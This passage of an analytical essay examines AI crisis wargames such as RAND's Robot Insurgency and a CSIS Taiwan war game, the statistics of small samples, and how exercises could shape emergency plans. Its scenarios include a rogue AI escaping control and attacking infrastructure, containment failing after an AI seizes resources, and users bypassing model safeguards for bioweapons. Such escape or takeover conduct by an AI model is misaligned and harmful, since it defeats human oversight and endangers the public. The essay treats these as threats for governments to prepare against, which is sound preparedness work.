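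These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the players represent the people whose behaviour matters, but neither is true of these games. The same few facilitators ran many of the Intelligence Rising games, so one facilitator's habits could affect many results. If the 43 games contain only as much information as 15 independent ones, the upper bound rises to 18%.

RAND's players were not a random sample of officials. Smith and colleagues looked first for people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added others from national security agencies, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom earlier invitees recommended. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but people who recommend one another may think alike, and a real Principals Committee will probably include someone who has never taken an interest in AI. Extra runs give a more precise estimate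 of what people like these players would do, but they don't make the players more representative.

Claims about causes need even more runs, because researchers have to compare groups. Suppose RAND had given two of its four groups an extra clue pointing to China, and only those two mobilised. This could happen by chance even if the clue had no effect. If two of the groups were going to mobilise anyway, random assignment would give the clue to exactly those two one time in six. With six groups, three of them given the clue and three going to mobilise anyway, the chance of an exact match falls to one in 20.

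Real effects are rarely so clear-cut. If the clue raised the share of groups that mobilise from 50% to 80%, researchers would need about 39 groups with the clue and 39 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% standard. With a dozen players in each group, testing one clue in one scenario would take more than 900 people. Smaller groups would reduce that number, and students would be easier to recruit than former deputy secretaries.

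### Objections to exploratory games, and their defence

Small samples are a problem in wargaming generally, not only in simulations of AI crises. In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson write that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they have reviewed lack adequate statistics and control runs. They sympathise with the designers, because players, adjudicators and the structure of a game can all affect its outcome, and testing all these influences would take more games than even a well-funded organiser could run with human players.

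RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency exercise between runs. This made sense because the exercise was meant to explore a problem, and there is little point in repeating a question that confused the previous group. But if the fourth group reacts differently from the first, the reason could be the players or the new wording.

The organisers interpreted their own notes, which is probably a more serious weakness. Even independent readers can disagree about how someone reached a decision. Green asked five economics students to rate how far each game theorist's explanation showed the use of game theory. Their ratings scored 0.42 on a standard measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect. The students read short written answers to a direct question, whereas RAND's analysts had to find the decisive points in two hours of conversation.

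RAND could address part of this with little effort. Before leaving the room, every player could write down a recommendation and the main reason for it, much as Green's players filled in a questionnaire. Two outsiders could then sort the answers separately, and the after-action report could include the counts and how often the two disagreed.

Sponsors can also have an interest in the result. PolicyEd notes that organisations have changed the rules of games to influence the outcome and leaked results that helped their cause. Goldblum and Reddie worry that, in the worst case, the people who adjudicate moves could steer a game toward a conclusion that justifies a programme the sponsor already wants.

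Defenders of exploratory games reply that the games aren't meant to measure how often outcomes occur. Smith and colleagues use games because the important factors in an AI crisis, and how they relate, are still unknown. They plan to look for trends only after they have run a single scenario enough times. Panda and Reddie think much of the value of a game played once or twice comes from how and why players reach a decision, so they consider the discussion afterwards essential.

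The economist Thomas Schelling made perhaps the best argument for such games when he observed that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them, however rigorous or imaginative they are. An analyst working alone can compare only the responses they have already thought of. A player with a different background may quickly suggest another, and that suggestion is useful even if it is rare.

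Schelling's point also limits what we can learn from a response that never comes up. Four groups may all overlook an option for the same reason the designers did. If one group in ten would think of a particular idea, the chance that it comes up at least once is 34% in four runs, 65% in ten and 94% in 26. Exploration therefore benefits from repetition as well, and the short exercises with many kinds of players that RAND prefers are a good way to get it. But if all the players come from the same professional circle, an idea foreign to that circle may not appear even in 100 runs.

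This is a sound defence of exploratory games as a source of questions. It is less convincing when an after-action report says that "many participants" wanted something and then recommends that the government pay for it. Readers will take this to mean that many officials hold the view. RAND would do better to defend the recommendation on its merits. For example, faster attribution of cyberattacks may be a good investment even if only one player asked for it, because knowing who attacked can change the best response.

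### Which claims do the AI exercises support?

Most of RAND's published findings are about what is possible, or about what players think is missing. Shenk and colleagues, for instance, used their pandemic games to propose better monitoring of proliferation and stronger counterintelligence. The games are good enough evidence to justify examining these ideas. Similarly, the collapsed treaty in Intelligence Rising shows one way an agreement can fail, and a negotiator could check a real draft for the same weakness.

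Robot Insurgency comes close to supporting a causal claim, but the crisis grew worse just as the players learned who was responsible, and every group played the second turn with that knowledge. RAND could run a proper test by revealing the culprit at the start to a randomly chosen half of the groups.

The Stanford wargame about the Taiwan Strait has a stronger design for identifying causes, because the researchers varied facts about the weapon at random. With 48 teams, it could detect large effects but could easily miss small ones. Any effect it found would apply most directly to that crisis and to experts like those who played. The two AI Futures Project exercises about a pause were run only once each, so they are much weaker evidence about causes.

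Intelligence Rising provides the most evidence about how often outcomes occur, enough to reasonably conclude that theft of AI secrets is common in the game and delaying transformative AI is rare. Future facilitators can use these results to know what to expect, but it is less clear what governments can learn from them, because the rules reward winning and the players were not heads of state. The high rate of nuclear use in Payne's games has a similar limit, since it comes from three language models under one set of rules.

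No AI exercise yet justifies confidence about how a particular government will respond. Organisers would need to run something like Green's test on real decisions about AI that governments are about to make. Several groups could play the officials, companies and foreign governments involved in each decision, and the organisers could record the groups' choices before the real decisions became public. Other people would predict the same decisions without role-play, to show whether role-play had improved the predictions.

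Twenty decisions would be enough for a first result. With three options for each, random guessing would get about seven right on average, and 11 or more only about 4% of the time. If role-play were as accurate as in Green's studies, it would get about 12 right. Most of these decisions would be fairly ordinary, such as whether a regulator restricts a new model, so a good score would not show that role-play can predict what a president will do when an AI is taking over factories.

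## How simulations are used to prepare governments

Governments can prepare for a crisis even if nobody can predict how they will respond to it. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that events have repeatedly overturned presidents' plans. The September 11 attacks, for example, reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind such events, but they mostly failed to plan for the most difficult scenarios and had to rethink their strategies in a hurry.

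A simulation lets officials do some of that rethinking early. If groups disagree about whether to call Beijing, planners can ask what information would have settled the argument and what the government would need to carry out either choice.

### From discussion notes to a list of preparations

The government could use RAND's after-action reports to prepare for a crisis by collecting information relevant to each disputed judgment and building each missing capability or playbook. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure but did not know which it was, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. Smith and colleagues report that players also wanted estimates of the social and economic side effects of emergency measures. Analysts could start identifying the most vulnerable infrastructure and estimating these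 side effects before a crisis.

The first two columns of this table draw on what the Robot Insurgency players asked for. The third column covers whether a government would use each item regardless of who had attacked.

| What players needed to do | What a government could prepare | Useful whoever attacked? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the culprit | A team that can quickly analyse AI models and trace their owners | Yes |
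| Shut down dangerous machines and leave the rest running | A list of vulnerable systems, agreements with their makers, manual backups | Yes |
| Keep the country working | Secure communications; backups for finance, food and health care | Yes |
| Discourage other states from taking advantage | Deterrence options that leaders can adjust | Mostly |
| Coordinate with Beijing | A back channel on rogue AI | No |
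| Fight a rogue AI | Means of counterattack and rules of engagement | No |

A government may still want to prepare several options that it would use only in some cases, and planners can do this without first deciding which one is right. For example, a government loses little by having a channel to Beijing that it might never use.

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* uses "no-regret" more strictly than the players did, for investments that would benefit society even if a new risk never materialises. Backup power for hospitals passes this test, since hospitals lose power for many reasons. Shutdown switches for robots and vehicles would be useful whoever attacked, but they may fail the test, because if no attack ever came, the country would have paid for the switches and given hackers another target. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups discussed concerns about security and civil rights when they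 considered putting such switches in so many products.

### Playing the scenario again

Players who ask for a playbook don't know whether it would help, but organisers can test this by writing one and giving it to another group. In 2025 Smith and colleagues announced plans to do this by running Robot Insurgency again with better-developed courses of action. They also suggested letting some players attribute the attack quickly or giving them better-protected infrastructure, and asking players to critique playbooks written in advance.

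RAND has since compared results across scenarios, another step it announced that year, and published syntheses of games on loss of control, economic disruption and European crises. RAND's summaries of these reports describe playbooks that players wanted, but no games in which players had one to use. The public evidence therefore supports the lists of needs better than it supports any particular remedy.

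Asking players to critique a playbook tests it less well than making them use it. A former official may approve of a clear chain of command when reading the playbook, then ignore it in the simulation once the briefing turns alarming. Critique is still an easy way to catch obvious mistakes, such as a telephone number for an office that has closed.

RAND ran its information warfare exercise six times between January and June 1995, revising it along the way. Repeating the exercise helped refine the concepts and sometimes produced a rough consensus on next steps. But because both the scenario and the players changed, the series could not show whether the revisions helped.

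Organisers also have to decide how good an invented tool should be. In the earlier worked example about China and a rogue AI, perfect attribution was worth 18.75 points to a group that put the probability of Chinese guilt at 0.625. Suppose the tool instead names the right culprit 80% of the time, whoever it is, and the group follows it:

| Tool names | China attacked | A rogue AI attacked | Contribution to expected score |
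|---|---|---|---|
| China, so the group mobilises | 50% of cases, +10 | 7.5% of cases, −30 | 2.75 |
| A rogue AI, so the group cooperates | 12.5% of cases, −20 | 30% of cases, +20 | 3.5 |

The tool raises the expected score from −5 to 6.25. This gain of 11.25 points is 60% of what a perfect tool would add. But in 7.5% of cases the group would still mobilise against China over something an AI had done. Organisers should sometimes let the tool be wrong, because an exercise in which it is always right would overstate its value and could teach officials to trust it too much.

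CISA has come closest to completing the cycle, since it tested a draft of its AI playbook in a second exercise before publishing it. About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part in the two exercises, which Microsoft and Scale AI hosted. According to CISA, the playbook explains what the agency may do with information that partners share.

CISA's playbook is the clearest case of an AI exercise changing a government plan. It is fairly modest, since sharing information is voluntary. CISA describes testing the draft with companies, but not comparing them with companies that lacked it. The agency also promised to update the playbook regularly, which matters because AI companies reorganise often and an out-of-date contact list could waste the first hours of an emergency.

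### One complaint, from the notes to the rerun

Officials who played the FlowGPT exercises spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues list agreeing on escalation thresholds as one of the priorities that came out of the sessions. A government could turn that priority into the following draft plan. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Part of the plan | Draft |
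|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious AI-enabled attacks reach 100 on each of two consecutive days, or one attack cuts off an essential service for 24 hours |
| Owner | The head of the national cyber agency, with a named deputy |
| Deadline in a crisis | Declare an emergency within two hours; the cabinet meets within 12 |
| End | The emergency lapses after seven days unless the cabinet renews it |
| Deadline for preparation | The interior minister has the plan approved and sent to hospitals, utilities and local councils by 31 March |

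Requiring two days prevents many false alarms. Suppose the country normally suffers about 50 serious attacks a day, but one ordinary day in 50 reaches 100 by chance. A one-day trigger would produce about seven false alarms a year. A two-day trigger would produce about one every seven years if busy days were independent. Busy days probably cluster, so false alarms would be more frequent than that, but ministers would still have less reason to ignore the alarm.

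The drawback is a day's delay. If attacks double daily from 50, they reach 100 after one day, but the plan takes effect on the second day, when there are 200. The second part of the trigger limits this risk by allowing a declaration after one very damaging attack.

The trigger makes the cabinet meet, but ministers could still decide to leave FlowGPT running. The plan therefore keeps some of the benefits of improvisation while sparing officials an argument during the crisis that they could have had months earlier.

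To test the plan, organisers could recruit 16 new groups. Eight would play the original FlowGPT scenario, and four of these, chosen at random, would receive the plan. Organisers would time how long each group took to agree on whether it faced a crisis and to give its first order. If the plan had no effect, there would be a one in 70 chance (about 1.4%) that all four groups with it would be faster than all four without it. Fairly few runs can therefore reveal a difference in speed if it is large enough.

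The other eight groups would get a false alarm, in which the count rises only because the cyber agency has started classifying attacks differently. Four of them would again have the plan. A good group should discover the mistake and end the emergency. If the groups with the plan kept restricting services because the trigger had been met, the plan would have made them more confident but no better informed.

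Faster or more similar decisions are not necessarily better, because all eight groups with the plan might quickly make the same mistake. Organisers would need to write down beforehand what a good response includes, such as checking the figures and warning hospitals. Outside judges who did not know which groups had the plan could then score the decisions.

Running sixteen groups would be manageable, since Girven counted 52 runs in the year to October 2025. Finding enough senior officials would be harder, because 15 players in each group makes 240 people, and few governments could spare that many. Organisers could use smaller groups, or test the plan on junior staff before trying it with ministers.

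They should also test the plan on a different emergency. A trigger based on cyberattacks would be useless in the Viral Uplift pandemic, so training only on FlowGPT could repeat the mistake of planning in detail for flu. Having a named owner and deadlines would still help in a pandemic if the government changed the trigger and put a health official in charge.

### Members of Congress against an AI Beijing

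Organisations use these exercises for different reasons. RAND runs its games for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, mainly so they can practise making decisions in a crisis. Cass-Beggs and da Mota used the Canadian workshop as a starting point for more detailed planning. In July 2026 CSIS ran an exercise for people who could change the law.

Members of two House of Representatives committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with China, played in a CSIS war game alongside staff on 21 July, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) lists the subjects as AI-enabled cyber threats, the resilience of infrastructure, and what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos models. CSIS broadcast the opening statements but held the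 game in private, which may have made it easier for politicians to admit uncertainty.

In the scenario, set in summer 2027, Chinese forces had in effect quarantined Taiwan during a military exercise, and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the ports, railways and other transport networks that the armed forces would need. A bipartisan group played the US government against Red Kraken, an AI agent whose training material included Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

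Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five were newer weaknesses, such as logistics software and manipulated sensors. A side won a target by having three more tokens on it than its opponent. In the first of three moves, the Americans spread their defences and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. Red Kraken then added attacks on the commercial services that connect shippers with the government, and finally attacked the data used to schedule cargo.

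CSIS concludes that an adaptive attacker can find whatever the defenders leave exposed, but the rules probably account for much of that result. Suppose each side has 30 tokens, and the attacker sees the defence before moving and needs three more tokens than the defender to win a target. Winning all ten targets would take 60 tokens, 30 to match the Americans and three more for each target. The five least defended targets would take at most half of that, so the attacker can always win at least five, however the Americans distribute their tokens. CSIS may have used different numbers or hidden some of the allocations, but any game in which the attacker moves second and needs only a few successes will favour the attacker.

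Players could mistake the effects of the game's rules for lessons about China's behaviour. Organisers can reduce this risk by explaining those effects afterwards, or by having the same group defend against two opponents with different assumptions. CSIS says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. One game can show that the agent adapts to its opponent, but judging how closely it resembles Beijing would require comparing its decisions with Chinese decisions that were not in its training material.

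The recommendation to map the commercial software that military transport relies on does not depend on the tokens. CSIS cites a 2025 Microsoft report that a Chinese-sponsored group had tried to break into IT service providers, using stolen credentials to reach their customers. A government would have reason to map those connections even if Red Kraken had attacked something else.

The choice of scenario can also influence what politicians take from a game. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), Representative Michael McCaul calls the exercise important and argues for a "decisive American lead in the AI race". A game in which China attacks American ports gives players little reason to consider working with Beijing, whereas every Robot Insurgency group ended up wanting to. McCaul may well have held his view beforehand,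 and asking members for their views before and after the game would show whether playing it changed them.

Some lawmakers want more contact with China. Representative James Walkinshaw argued in November that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). A permanent dialogue could provide the back channel that RAND's players wanted, although someone can reach that conclusion without running a simulation.

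CSIS also urged Congress to renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats and to extend cybersecurity grants for state and local governments. One of the bills CSIS supported dates from June 2026, a month before the exercise, so the exercise may have helped it gain votes but cannot have inspired it. It is hard to attribute a law to an exercise because sponsors often have a bill ready beforehand and the exercise gives them another argument for it.

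CSIS's most unusual proposal is to test bills against an AI opponent while Congress is still drafting them. A committee considering a port security bill could learn in an afternoon that the agent gets around it by attacking scheduling software. This would be a good way to find gaps, but Congress should use several agents, since a law written to defeat one may work only because of that agent's habits. CSIS also wants Congress to fund more of these games and to work on them with think tanks like itself. CSIS stands to benefit from that advice, so an outside evaluation would be worth paying for.

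### Emergency plans and their owners

Researchers proposed emergency plans for AI before most of these exercises took place. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical emergencies: an AI escapes control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It examines how the federal government would detect and respond to each one. The study had no players, so it could identify missing institutions but not disagreements among officials.

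In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, some employees at an AI company think its new system threatens national security but do not know whom to tell. Wasil and colleagues therefore proposed a hotline staffed by specialists. They also recommended placing government auditors inside AI companies and setting "triggers" for activating emergency plans. Regular drills would reveal faults in the plans for officials to correct. A dedicated federal unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency.

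That unit would be responsible for the lessons. After-action reports usually address their recommendations to "policymakers" or "the US government", so every agency can assume that another will act. Wasil and colleagues called for clearer responsibilities across departments in 2024. RAND still recommended clear leads and clarified authorities for foreign influence campaigns after its games in 2025 and 2026, so at least that part of the problem seems to remain.

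RAND's proposal for loss-of-control incidents gives companies more of the work. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of these incidents and criteria for detecting them. Developers would write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, while governments would consider mandatory incident reporting.

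It makes sense for developers to rehearse, since they will often be the first to notice that something is wrong. But a company that rehearses alone cannot find out whether the government would understand its warning. A joint drill could begin with an engineer noticing odd behaviour and end with the cabinet's decision, so that organisers could measure how long the warning took to reach the cabinet. Two months passed before the Philadelphia police heard about Claude's false tip, which suggests that this delay can be longer than any cabinet debate.

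Responding quickly after detection may still not be enough. Somani and colleagues warn that containment could fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A plan that gives a minister 12 hours could work in an exercise that starts with the briefing, but fail in an emergency that began a week before it. Drills should therefore include some cases in which the warning comes too late, so that officials also practise recovering without the systems they have lost.

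### Does practice improve the real response?

Officials who improve in an exercise may not do better in a real emergency. They may learn what the organisers are looking for, or move to other jobs before an emergency happens. The responses to Katrina and to the encryption discovery are somewhat encouraging, but they are better evidence that having a plan helps than that rehearsing it does.

It is also difficult to compare organisations that rehearse with those that don't. Well-run agencies are more likely to hold exercises and to cope with emergencies, so they would look better even if they learned nothing from the exercises. A government could avoid this problem by choosing at random which agencies train first. For example, it could train 20 of 40 regional agencies this year and the rest next year. Before the second group starts, it could give all 40 an unannounced drill in which a routine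 report contains signs of an AI incident, then compare how many agencies in each group notice the signs and how quickly they tell the right person.

Each agency could also rate its own readiness before the drill. If training raised confidence by a third but the trained agencies were no quicker to spot the incident, the exercises would have made the country feel safer than it was. The drill would still differ considerably from a real emergency, but it would test people at their ordinary jobs, without a scenario from which they could tell that a crisis had begun.
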